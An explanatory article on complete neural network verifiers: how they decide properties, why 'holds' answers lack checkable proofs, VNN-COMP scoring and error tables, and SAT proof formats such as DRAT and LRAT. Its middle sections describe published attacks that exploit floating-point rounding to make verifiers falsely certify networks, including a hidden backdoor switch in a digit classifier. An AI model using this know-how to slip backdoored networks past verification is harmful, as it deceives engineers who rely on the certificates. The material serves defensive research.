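# Checkable proofs from complete neural network verifiers

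## Neural network verifiers and the two answers they give

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a precise statement about its behaviour, and tries to determine whether the statement is true for every input in a given range. Testing cannot do this, because the range usually contains infinitely many inputs and each test covers only one. A verifier analyses the whole range at once, using methods from optimisation and automated logic. Researchers have compared such programs every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP).

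The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, has examples of these statements. Its 45 small networks model a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, including the distance to an intruding aircraft and the relative speeds, and scores five possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), the engineers who designed the system wrote down the properties it should have. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

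### Networks and queries

Research on checkable proofs has focused on ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. In a ReLU network this function is ReLU(b) = max(b, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output layer does not apply it. A ReLU's phase is active if its input is positive and inactive if its input is negative. The rest of the network is linear, so if the phase of every ReLU is known, the whole network reduces to one linear formula.

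The verifier receives a query, which consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a condition on the outputs that describes a violation. For the ACAS Xu property, the allowed inputs are those with an intruder ahead and approaching, and the condition is that "clear of conflict" gets the best of the five scores. An allowed input that meets the condition is a counterexample. The engineer starts with a property that should hold for all allowed inputs. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that whoever writes the query has to negate this property by hand, because the usual file format for queries, VNN-LIB, can only express the search for a failure.

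A verifier returns "holds" when no allowed input produces a violation and "violated" when one does, normally with the counterexample attached. The literature mostly writes UNSAT for "holds" and SAT for "violated". A query is a set of constraints that describe a failure, and it is satisfiable if some values meet all of them, so SAT means the property is violated. The term SAT is also used for a kind of program, the SAT solver, which decides whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a satisfying assignment. An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic and other mathematics. VNN-COMP has a benchmark called SAT ReLU, named after SAT formulas, in which the correct answer to half the queries is UNSAT.

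Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, explain their method on a toy network with two inputs, two ReLUs and one output:

- b1 = x1 − x2
- f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = −2·f1
- f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f2

The allowed inputs are 2 ≤ x1 ≤ 3 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1, and the property is violated if any of them gives an output y with 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5. For every allowed input, x1 − x2 is at least 1, so f1 is at least 1, b2 is at most −2, and f2 is 0. The output is therefore always 0, and the property holds.

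The paper also assumes bounds on the intermediate variables: −0.5 ≤ b1 ≤ 0.5, 0 ≤ f1 ≤ 0.5 and −0.5 ≤ b2 ≤ 0.5. (The bounds 0.25 ≤ f2 ≤ 0.5 follow from y = f2.) These assumed bounds do not come from the network and conflict with it, since b1 is at least 1 on the allowed inputs. Read literally, they make the query contradictory even without the ReLU constraints. This does not harm the paper's proof, because none of its contradictions depends on the assumed bounds, though they do appear in its arithmetic.

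### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when a counterexample exists. Some programs are deliberately unsound. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples inputs, uses optimisation to push the outputs towards their extremes, and returns "holds" if the outputs it reached rule out a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

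A verifier is complete if its method, given enough time and exact arithmetic, always reaches "holds" or "violated". In practice, most verifiers compute with rounded numbers, which can produce wrong answers, and even a complete verifier can run out of time. On six image classifiers trained for robustness, α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, left 2,994 of 60,000 queries undecided with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. An incomplete verifier may also stop with "unknown" long before any time limit because its method has no steps left.

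### How a complete verifier searches

One way to build a complete verifier starts from linear programming, the problem of finding values for variables that satisfy given linear equations and bounds, usually while maximizing some linear quantity. A verifier can often skip the maximization and just check whether such values exist. The toy query has a linear part, made up of the equations for b1, b2 and y and the bounds on the variables, and two nonlinear constraints, one for each ReLU.

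The simplex method is the classic algorithm for linear programs. It keeps the equations in a table that expresses some of the variables in terms of the others, together with a trial value for every variable. The trial values always satisfy the equations but may break the bounds. At each step the method picks a variable outside its bounds and moves another variable to bring it back, rewriting the table as it goes. It stops when every variable is within its bounds, or when it reaches an equation showing that some variable can never be brought within its bounds.

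Suppose a verifier runs the simplex method on the linear part of the toy query, keeping only one of the paper's extra bounds, f1 ≥ 0. The method may return x1 = 2, x2 = 0, b1 = 2, f1 = 0, b2 = 0 and f2 = y = 0.25. These values satisfy every equation and lie in the violation range, but the network could never produce them, because when b1 is 2, f1 must be ReLU(2) = 2. The verifier then makes a case split, dividing the query into one subquery where f1 is inactive and one where it is active. In each subquery, the ReLU becomes a linear constraint.

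If f1 is inactive, b1 is at most 0, which contradicts b1 ≥ 1. If f1 is active, then f1 = b1, and the simplex method still finds values that satisfy the linear part, because nothing yet ties f2 to b2. So the verifier splits again, on f2. If f2 is inactive, f2 is 0, but the query requires it to be at least 0.25. If f2 is active, b2 cannot be negative. In this case the simplex method derives the equation b2 = −2·x1 + 2·x2. Raising b2 would require lowering x1 or raising x2, but x1 is already at its minimum of 2 and x2 is at its maximum of 1, so b2 is at most −2. All three cases end in a contradiction, so the verifier can return "holds".

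Every split can double the work. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives 2^300 combinations of phases, a 91-digit number. Verifiers stay far below this worst case by deriving tighter bounds during the search, since a tight bound can fix the phase of a ReLU without a split. In the toy network, b1 ≥ 1, so f1 is active and needs no split.

Bound propagation computes such bounds with less computation, without solving a linear program. It passes ranges, or more refined linear bounds, through the network layer by layer. For example, b1 lies between 1 and 4, so f1 does too, and b2 lies between −8 and −2, so f2 is 0. Bound propagation runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), but its ranges are often too wide because it loses information about how the neurons depend on one another.

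Simple range bounds can be too loose to decide a query. For example, a network might compute y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding these ranges gives an upper bound of 2 on y, although the true maximum is 1. This bound can't rule out the violation y ≥ 1.5, so the query stays undecided. Splitting on the sign of x makes one term zero in each half, which lowers the bound to 1 and settles the query.

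The general scheme, branch and bound, splits the query into parts, computes a bound for each part, discards the parts that the bound settles, and splits the rest again. The bounds may be loose as long as they are sound. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the version that splits on the sign of a ReLU's input. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed that earlier verifiers, including those that use case splits and linear programs, are special cases of branch and bound.

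SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting. It returned "holds" 544 times in the main track, while α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, did so 1,982 times. The difference is only a rough measure of how much splitting helps, because some of it is due to other refinements in α,β-CROWN.

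### Why "violated" is easy to check and "holds" is not

If we change the violation in the toy query to 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5, a verifier should return "violated", perhaps with the input x1 = 2, x2 = 0. Anyone can check this answer by running the network on that input, which gives b1 = 2, f1 = 2, b2 = −4, f2 = 0 and y = 0, a value in the forbidden range. The check is valid however the verifier found the input, even if its code has many bugs.

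The organisers of VNN-COMP check counterexamples this way. They run the submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and compare the result with the query. Rounding makes a few cases doubtful. If an output misses the violation condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still gets its points, but Ladner and colleagues do not count the result as evidence against another tool's "holds" answer.

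A "holds" answer comes with nothing comparable. It is a claim about every point in the allowed set, so no single run of the network can confirm it. A million test runs of the original toy query would all give y = 0 and still leave the other inputs unchecked. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) makes the same complaint about security analyses that rely on SAT and SMT solvers, writing that "there is nothing to inspect" when the solver reports that no attack exists.

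The competition has no direct way to check "holds" answers. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the "violated" answer only if its counterexample is valid. A tool therefore receives the 150-point penalty for a wrong "holds" only if another tool finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN returned 1,982 "holds" answers and 1,182 "violated" ones, so most of its answers could not be checked directly. The organisers name proofs for "holds" as a longer-term goal.

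The asymmetry has a deeper reason in computational complexity theory. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, where "short" means at most polynomial in the size of the question. The class coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof. Whether a query has a counterexample is a question in NP, and the obvious short proof is the counterexample itself.

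In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found a gap in that argument as it appears in the original proof by Katz and colleagues. An input is a list of real numbers, and the proof does not rule out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by guessing the phase of each ReLU instead of the input. Fixing the phases leaves a linear program. By a standard theorem, if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that takes only polynomially many digits to write. Every violated query therefore has a short counterexample.

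The question is also NP-complete, which means that it is at least as hard as any other in NP. The proof turns Boolean formulas into networks, as does the SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes a formula with v variables and c clauses as a network with a single hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs. A counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so confirming "holds" for such a network proves that the formula has none. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that deciding "holds" is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and even if the query only compares that output with a threshold.

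Isac and colleagues observe that if every "holds" answer had a short, quickly checkable proof, NP and coNP would be equal. Whether they are equal is an open problem, but most complexity theorists expect that they differ. If they do differ, no proof format can keep proofs of "holds" short for all queries.

This is a worst-case result, so many particular queries may still have short proofs, and the toy query needs only three cases. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. A fixed limit on the number of inputs helps less. To decide whether a network's output is ever positive, simple enumeration takes time with an exponent that grows with the number of inputs multiplied by the number of layers. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network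 Verification* that this is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard Boolean formulas are to solve.

### Certificates, checkers and the trusted base

A certificate, which many authors call a proof, is data that a verifier outputs so that another program can confirm its answer. For "violated", the certificate is the counterexample. For "holds" on the toy query, it can be a record of the search. The record lists the split on f1, the split on f2 when f1 is active, and the reason each of the three resulting cases contains no counterexample. For the last case, the reason is a short list of multipliers, called a Farkas vector, that combines the equations into one that no allowed values can satisfy.

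A program called the checker reads this record. It confirms that the certificate starts from the query in question and that each split covers both phases of a ReLU, and it redoes the arithmetic at each dead end. It does not have to decide which ReLU to split on or find the multipliers, the tasks that make verifiers large and intricate. Isac and colleagues describe a checker that traverses the tree and forms linear combinations without using division.

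The trusted base is everything that must be correct for the final claim to be true. If a user accepts a "holds" without a certificate, the trusted base includes the whole verifier, any linear programming solver or GPU library it calls, and all of its rounded arithmetic. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) argue for certificates on the grounds that proving programs this complex correct is typically infeasible. Once a checker accepts a certificate, the user no longer has to trust the verifier, but still has to trust the checker, the code that reads the query from its file, the compiler and the machine. The query must also describe the violation the engineer had in mind, which no certificate can establish. Philipp, whose system checks the answers of SAT and SMT solvers, attaches to every result a manifest of what the reader still has to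 trust.

A rejected certificate does not show whether the network satisfies the property. If the verifier had written one wrong multiplier for the toy query, a checker would reject the certificate even though the property holds.

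## How a verifier's claim that a property holds can be wrong

A verifier whose method is sound can still wrongly report that a property holds, for two reasons. Rounding can lead to a false answer even if the code follows the method correctly. The code can also contain ordinary programming errors, such as a wrong index or a misread result from another program.

### Terms that disappear in a sum

Most numerical software uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the usual format in optimisation software, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal digits. Single precision, which is common on GPUs, keeps 24 binary digits, or about 7 decimal digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to a number the format can hold.

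A small number can vanish when a program adds it to a much larger one. On a machine that keeps four significant decimal digits, 10,000 + 1 gives 10,000, because 10,001 needs five. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. If the machine then subtracts 10,000, it gets 0, but if it subtracts first and adds the 1 afterwards, it gets the correct result, 1.

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates a query into a mixed integer linear program (MILP). This is a linear program in which some variables must be integers. In MIPVerify's program, a variable that is 0 or 1 represents the phase of a ReLU. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that satisfy the whole program, and MIPVerify returns "holds" if there are none.

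Their simplest network has one input x between 0 and 1 and one very large weight ω. With one of the paper's settings it computes:

- A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- B = ReLU(1 − 3·A)
- C = ReLU(ω·B − ω + 1)
- D = ReLU(1 − 2·C)

The network assigns x to one class if C ≥ D and to the other if C < D. If x is at most 0.5, then A is 0 and B is 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1 and D = 0. For larger x, B is below 1, and ω magnifies the shortfall so much that C is 0 and D is 1 (except in a tiny interval just above 0.5). The query is whether any allowed input gets a different class from x = 0.75. The input x = 0.25 does, so the correct answer is "violated".

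Now let ω be 2^54, about 18 million billion. Double-precision numbers just above this value are 4 apart, so ω + 1 rounds back to ω. If the solver adds the 1 before it subtracts ω, it gets C = 0 for every x, and the whole input range appears to belong to one class. When the network runs, it avoids this error by adding the constant term last. The network's creator can choose that order, but the solver's order depends on internal heuristics that MIPVerify does not control. Zombori and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order with a suitable network.

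The tests covered 500 variants of the slope in B, each with 17 values of ω from 2^54 to 2^70. MIPVerify gave a false "holds" in every test, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver.

A single weight of 2^54 would look suspicious, so the attack was also tested with ω spread over 20 or 50 extra layers, whose weights multiply to ω. With 50 layers, the average weight only needs to be about 2. The attack still worked in every test with ω above 2^54. At 2^54, the verifier falsely reported that the property holds for between 92% and 99% of the networks with all three solvers, depending on the slope and the number of layers.

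The network can also serve as a hidden switch. Zombori and colleagues built it into a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, where the top-left pixel is 0 in every image. When that pixel exceeds 0.05, the switch adds one to the digit the classifier would otherwise predict. They ran MIPVerify with every pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1, which is enough to trigger the switch in any image. The true error rate under such changes is 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the switch.

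Preliminary tests of other verifiers gave mixed results. On the classifier with the switch, nnenum wrongly returned "safe" for 180 of 980 images and left the other 800 undecided, while RefinePoly wrongly returned "safe" for 33 of 980. Neurify returned "safe" for all 1,000 images, but its bounds included infinite and undefined values, so a programming error may have caused these results. ReluVal, which computes with intervals, gave correct answers on the small network but could not process the larger one.

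The proposed defence is to change every weight at random by a tiny fraction of its size, for example one part in a billion, before verification. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel exactly, and they leave a remainder in the millions, so the lost 1 no longer matters. The remainder is about equally likely to be positive or negative. If it is negative, C is always 0 and the switch stays off. If it is positive, the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it.

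With this change, and with Gurobi as the solver, MIPVerify gave the correct answer for all the small networks whose behaviour survived the perturbation. For a classifier with a working switch, it exposed the switch in 98.3% of the test images. Larger perturbations exposed it less often, in only 75.85% of the images for a perturbation of one part in a thousand. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 98.11% with the smallest perturbation. Since half of the perturbed networks have a dead switch, Zombori and colleagues suggest either repeating the check with new perturbations or approving the perturbed network in place of the original.

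They claim only that this stops their own attack, and they expect other attacks to be possible. Running the verifier at higher precision than the network would not rule out attacks either, because an attacker could design a network that relies on a rounding error the verifier does not make.

### Differences smaller than the error

Rounding can also cause large relative errors when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers, because the leading digits cancel and much of what remains is error from earlier steps. A classifier's decision depends on such differences between class scores. Suppose two scores are 8.4126 and 8.4124. Rounded to four digits, they become 8.413 and 8.412, so their difference is 0.001, five times the true value.

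Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this effect against MIPVerify without changing the network at all. They trained two robust image classifiers, one on MNIST and one on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the image, and two ordinary layers. The attack has three steps:

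1. Darken an image until the verifier only just returns "holds" for it. A search brings the brightness to within one ten-millionth of the point where the answer changes.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed input where the correct class wins by the smallest margin. To do this, the search raises the margin that the query demands until the verifier returns a counterexample.
3. Add tiny random changes to that input, keeping those that shrink the margin, until the running network misclassifies it.

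Jia and Rinard prove that images suitable for the first step exist for any continuous network that classifies some input robustly but does not put every input in the same class. Training a better network therefore does not remove the problem.

They tested 32 images from each dataset on five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, for a total of 320 cases. They found counterexamples in 82 cases, 66 for CIFAR10 and 16 for MNIST. Winograd convolution, the fastest method, has the largest rounding errors and accounted for 32 of the 82, although it made up only a fifth of the cases. Many of the searches that found no counterexample failed because MIPVerify ran out of time, so the success rate partly depends on the verifier's speed.

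These results differ from the attack on the ω network, where the verifier's answer is false even in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard checked each counterexample by running the network in single precision, so their experiment does not distinguish the effects of rounding in the verifier from those of rounding in the deployed network.

Incomplete verifiers are harder to exploit this way because their bounds leave some slack. CROWN, a bound propagation method, confirmed robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. To attack CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design a network for the purpose. Its two outputs are a neuron u and the constant 0.0000001. In exact arithmetic, u is 0 for every allowed input, but its constant term is as large as it can be without making u positive for some of them. CROWN correctly derives that u never becomes active and returns "holds".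 When the network runs, rounding pushes u above 0.0000001 for some inputs, which changes the class. This happened with all five convolution methods.

An obvious remedy is a safety margin, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject it because complete verifiers that use floating-point numbers give no limit on the size of their errors, and an attacker who designs the network can scale its scores at will. They consider three alternatives:

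- An exact MILP solver would remove rounding from the search. The translation of the network into a linear program would also have to be exact, and in 2020 nobody had studied whether such solvers were fast enough for neural networks.
- A verifier can round every bound in the safe direction, so that the true value always lies inside. This is cheaper, but if the bounds are also to cover the running network's errors, they are valid only for a particular way of running it.
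- A network can restrict its weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding to the nearest step removes the error completely. In 2020, few researchers had studied how to train and verify such networks.

### Programming errors and tests with known answers

Programming errors have also produced many false "holds" answers. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou returned "holds" for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a more complicated type of image classifier. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of these queries. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the answers later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou called.

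Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. The verifier ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds it has computed. Valid bounds contain the value from every run, so a value that falls outside them by more than rounding can explain reveals an error. This test catches bounds that are too narrow at the sampled inputs, but it can miss other errors, such as a case that the search skips.

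A direct test of a verifier's "holds" answers needs queries that are known to have counterexamples. Such a query is of little use if its counterexample is easy to find, because most verifiers start with a quick attack. This is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input step by step in the direction that most lowers the correct class's score relative to the others. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns "violated" and never runs the code that might wrongly return "holds".

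SoundnessBench therefore hides its counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues start with synthetic inputs and a range of allowed changes around each. For half of the inputs, they pick a random point in the range and a wrong class for it. They then train the network to misclassify the chosen points and to classify everything else in the ranges correctly. For the second goal, they use adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the network and trains it on the inputs that the attack finds.

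The two goals conflict, and simple training did not work well. If the wrong class won by a large margin at a planted point, attacks could find the point easily, so the training requires only a small margin. Learning to resist a new attack also tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so Zhou and colleagues trained it on the results of several recent attacks at once. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find or that the network classified correctly. The other half of the inputs have no planted counterexample, so verifier developers cannot assume that the answer "holds" is always wrong.

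The result was 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, which exposed bugs in the well-established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A good result on this test is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a verifier that runs out of time on a query has made no mistake, but its code for returning "holds" has not been tested.

The answers in SAT ReLU come from logic instead of training. Its 100 networks encode random Boolean formulas with between 2 and 100 variables. Each formula is a list of three-term clauses that must all be true at once. Each network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. Its first output must reach 1, which happens on 0-or-1 inputs only if every clause is true. Its second output must not exceed 0, which rules out inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

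Each clause needs only one ReLU. For example, "a or b or not c" is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. For 0-or-1 inputs, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 then and 0 otherwise. The first output can be 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs. Two more ReLUs per variable can restrict it to 0 and 1, since ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A verifier that reports "holds" for any of the 50 satisfiable formulas is wrong, even if no verifier ever finds the satisfying input.

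### Errors in the competitions

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes a scoring system that the 2026 competition kept. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150 points, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. If tools disagree, the tool that returned "violated" has the burden of proof. Seven tools took part in 2025, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and SobolBox last.

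The penalty for one incorrect answer cancels the points from 15 correct ones. A tool that guesses "holds" therefore gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. In practice the threshold is lower, because the organisers can't catch every mistake.

The 2026 competition required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within the query's limits and kept a small tolerance only for the outputs. Earlier competitions had accepted inputs outside the limits by up to a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this input tolerance changes the question. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the allowed inputs are 0 to 1, and any output of at least 1.00005 is a violation. The property holds because no output exceeds 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, however, the input 1.0001 would count as allowed and would violate the property, so "holds" and "violated"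 would both be correct.

The report on the 2026 competition lists incorrect answers for eight tools in the main track:

| Tool | Accepted "holds" | Accepted "violated" | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
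| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |

The last column counts both false "holds" results, which are dangerous, and "violated" results with an invalid or missing counterexample, which are a nuisance but mislead nobody because the check catches them. NeuralSAT's 94 errors are therefore not necessarily 94 false claims of safety.

Most of Agate's errors are probably of the harmless kind. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid, which is consistent with the organisers accepting none of the tool's "violated" answers. Ladner and colleagues give no causes for the other tools' errors. The organisers have published each tool's results for every query, so a reader could separate the two kinds by looking up which answer the tool gave.

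Five tools have no recorded errors: PyRAT, NNV, n2v, Bright and Vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding assistant. This does not show that all their "holds" answers are true. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. PyRAT's developers claim protection against rounding errors only for calculations on CPUs, and in 2026 the tool ran on a machine with a GPU. Few errors are recorded even for SobolBox, which returns "holds" without trying to prove it. The organisers accepted 204 such answers and recorded at most two false ones.

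### Why a false "holds" goes unnoticed

In the competition, a false "holds" is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, so errors are most likely to go unnoticed on the hardest queries. A "holds" is also most valuable on these queries, because no other tool can settle them.

The choice of queries can make false answers harder to catch. The vision transformer benchmark excludes queries for which a strong PGD attack found a counterexample, because its designers wanted difficult queries. This made Marabou's false answers hard to catch, since the other tools could find few or no counterexamples to the remaining queries. The benchmark's current description warns that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. For another image benchmark, CIFAR100, the same team deliberately kept some queries with known counterexamples, around 18%.

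Attacks can also miss counterexamples that are designed to be easy to construct. Zombori and colleagues ran two standard attacks on the digit classifier with the hidden switch. The attacks succeeded on more than 30% and more than 90% of the images, because changing a single pixel was enough to trigger the switch. With a trigger that required a particular pattern in a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, neither attack found the switch, and their success rates fell below 3%, the same as for the original classifier.

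Agreement between verifiers is not strong evidence if they share components. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN compute their bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA, so an error there could affect both. Several tools also call Gurobi. Even separate solvers can make the same error, as all three did on the ω network. Outside a competition, an engineer may run only one verifier and have no other result to compare.

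The 2026 competition did not fully use the answers it already had. Ladner and colleagues write that they will explore treating known answers as the ground truth, which would expose a false "holds" on a satisfiable SAT ReLU formula even if no tool found the satisfying input. For all other queries, they have a longer-term goal of proofs for "holds", so that tools would have to justify either answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods for producing proofs work only with particular verifiers, whereas planted counterexamples can test any verifier.

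## Proofs that a Boolean formula has no solution

It is easy to test a solution from a SAT solver or a network verifier, but not a "no solution" answer. Modern SAT solvers can often handle millions of variables, but Baek, Carneiro and Heule (2021) point out in *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* that the solvers' code has become too complex to accept on faith or to prove correct directly. More than ten years ago, developers therefore made "no solution" answers checkable by having their SAT solvers write a proof with each one.

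### Clauses, unit propagation and conflicts

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as b or "not b". A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a SAT solver works on a list of clauses that must all be true. Philipp uses this example:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

Each of the four ways to choose a and b makes one of the clauses false, so the formula has no solution.

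Solvers avoid trying every combination by using unit propagation. If all literals but one in a clause are false, the remaining literal must be true. Setting it to true may force a literal in another clause, and so on. If every literal in some clause becomes false, the solver has reached a conflict, and no solution is compatible with its choices so far.

Suppose the solver guesses that a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes clause 2 false. The solver concludes that a must be true and adds the one-literal clause "a" to its list as a learned clause. Now a is true without any guess, so clause 3 forces b to be true, which makes clause 4 false. This conflict does not depend on a guess, so the solver can add the empty clause, which has no literals and can never be true.

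### Two tests for a new clause

The list of learned clauses, ending with the empty clause, is already a proof. To check it, a program must test each new clause without relying on how the solver found it.

The simplest test is reverse unit propagation (RUP). The checker assumes that every literal in the new clause is false and runs unit propagation on the clauses it already has. If this leads to a conflict, no solution can make the new clause false, so the checker can add it without losing any solutions. For the clause "a", the test repeats the solver's reasoning. The empty clause has no literals to assume false, so unit propagation has to reach a conflict from the existing clauses alone.

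The checker has to accept "a" before it can accept the empty clause, because every clause in the original formula has two literals and unit propagation needs a clause with one literal to start. A proof therefore has to include enough intermediate clauses for unit propagation to verify every step.

Some solvers also add clauses that do not follow from the formula. Suppose the formula is the single clause "a or b". The clause "a" does not follow, because setting a to false and b to true satisfies the formula. But no clause contains "not a", so any solution is still a solution after a is changed to true. Adding "a" therefore removes some solutions but never all of them. A proof that no solution exists can use such steps, because if the formula has no solution after the clause is added, it had none before.

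The RAT (resolution asymmetric tautology) condition generalises this idea. One literal of the new clause serves as the pivot. For every existing clause that contains the pivot's negation, the checker combines the new clause with the existing clause's other literals. The new clause meets the condition if every combined clause passes the RUP test.

Adding the new clause is safe because any solution that makes it false can be turned into one that makes it true by flipping the pivot's variable. The flip can only break existing clauses that contain the pivot's negation. For each of these, the combined clause was true before the flip and the new clause was false, so another literal in the existing clause was true. The flip does not affect that literal, so the existing clause stays true.

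Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, note that RAT steps and deletions can express all the techniques of the leading solvers. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for "a and b", a definition that cannot be derived from the original clauses.

Proofs also contain lines that delete clauses. Deleting a clause cannot remove a solution, so the checker accepts every deletion without a test. Deletions make checking faster, because unit propagation has fewer clauses to search. They can also make a RAT step possible. For example, if the formula consists of the clauses "a or b" and "not a or c", the clause "a" does not meet the RAT condition, because the combined clause "a or c" fails the RUP test. After the proof deletes "not a or c", the clause "a" meets the condition because no remaining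 clause contains "not a".

DRAT-trim, the standard checker for such proofs, ignores deletions of one-literal clauses to keep the program simple and fast. Heule (2016) explains in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* that this can make a valid proof invalid and vice versa, so the program prints a warning. An accepted proof still shows that the formula has no solution, because the proof is valid without the ignored deletions.

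### DRAT, LRAT and FRAT

DRAT, the format that DRAT-trim reads, is named after deletion and RAT. Each line contains one clause, with the pivot first, and a "d" at the start marks a deletion. LRAT (linear RAT) adds an identifier at the start of each line and hints at the end. The hints list the clauses that unit propagation needs, in order. The two steps of the example look like this:

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
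|---|---|---|
| Add the clause "a" | a 0 | 5 a 0 1 2 0 |
| Add the empty clause | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

Each list ends with a zero. Real files use numbers for variables and a minus sign for "not", so a becomes 1 and "not b" becomes −2.

The first LRAT line defines clause 5, which contains only a, and gives clauses 1 and 2 as hints. To check it, assume a is false. Clause 1 is "a or b", so b must be true. Clause 2 is "a or not b", and both of its literals are now false. This conflict shows that clause 5 follows from clauses 1 and 2. The second line defines clause 6, which is empty, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. Clause 5 makes a true, clause 3 then makes b true, and both literals of clause 4 are false. This conflict shows that the empty clause follows from the formula, so the formula has no solution.

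A DRAT checker performs the same tests but has to find the useful clauses itself. Baek and colleagues write that checking a DRAT proof typically takes about twice as long as solving the formula, whereas checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time by comparison.

The hints for a RAT step come in groups. A negative number identifies a clause that contains the pivot's negation, and the positive numbers after it identify the clauses that refute the corresponding combined clause. The checker must also search the whole formula to confirm that the hints cover every clause with the negated pivot.

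In 2016, writing hints directly would have slowed solvers down and complicated their code. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) therefore extended DRAT-trim to work as an elaborator, a program that reads a DRAT proof, finds the hints and writes an LRAT proof. Users don't have to trust the elaborator, because the LRAT checker rejects any proof step that its hints don't justify.

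DRAT-trim processes a proof backwards, as *Trimming Graphs Using Clausal Proof Optimization* (2019) explains. It marks the empty clause, finds the clauses needed to derive it, marks those, and continues towards the start, skipping unmarked clauses. The marked clauses in the proof form a shorter proof, and those in the original formula form a core that has no solution on its own.

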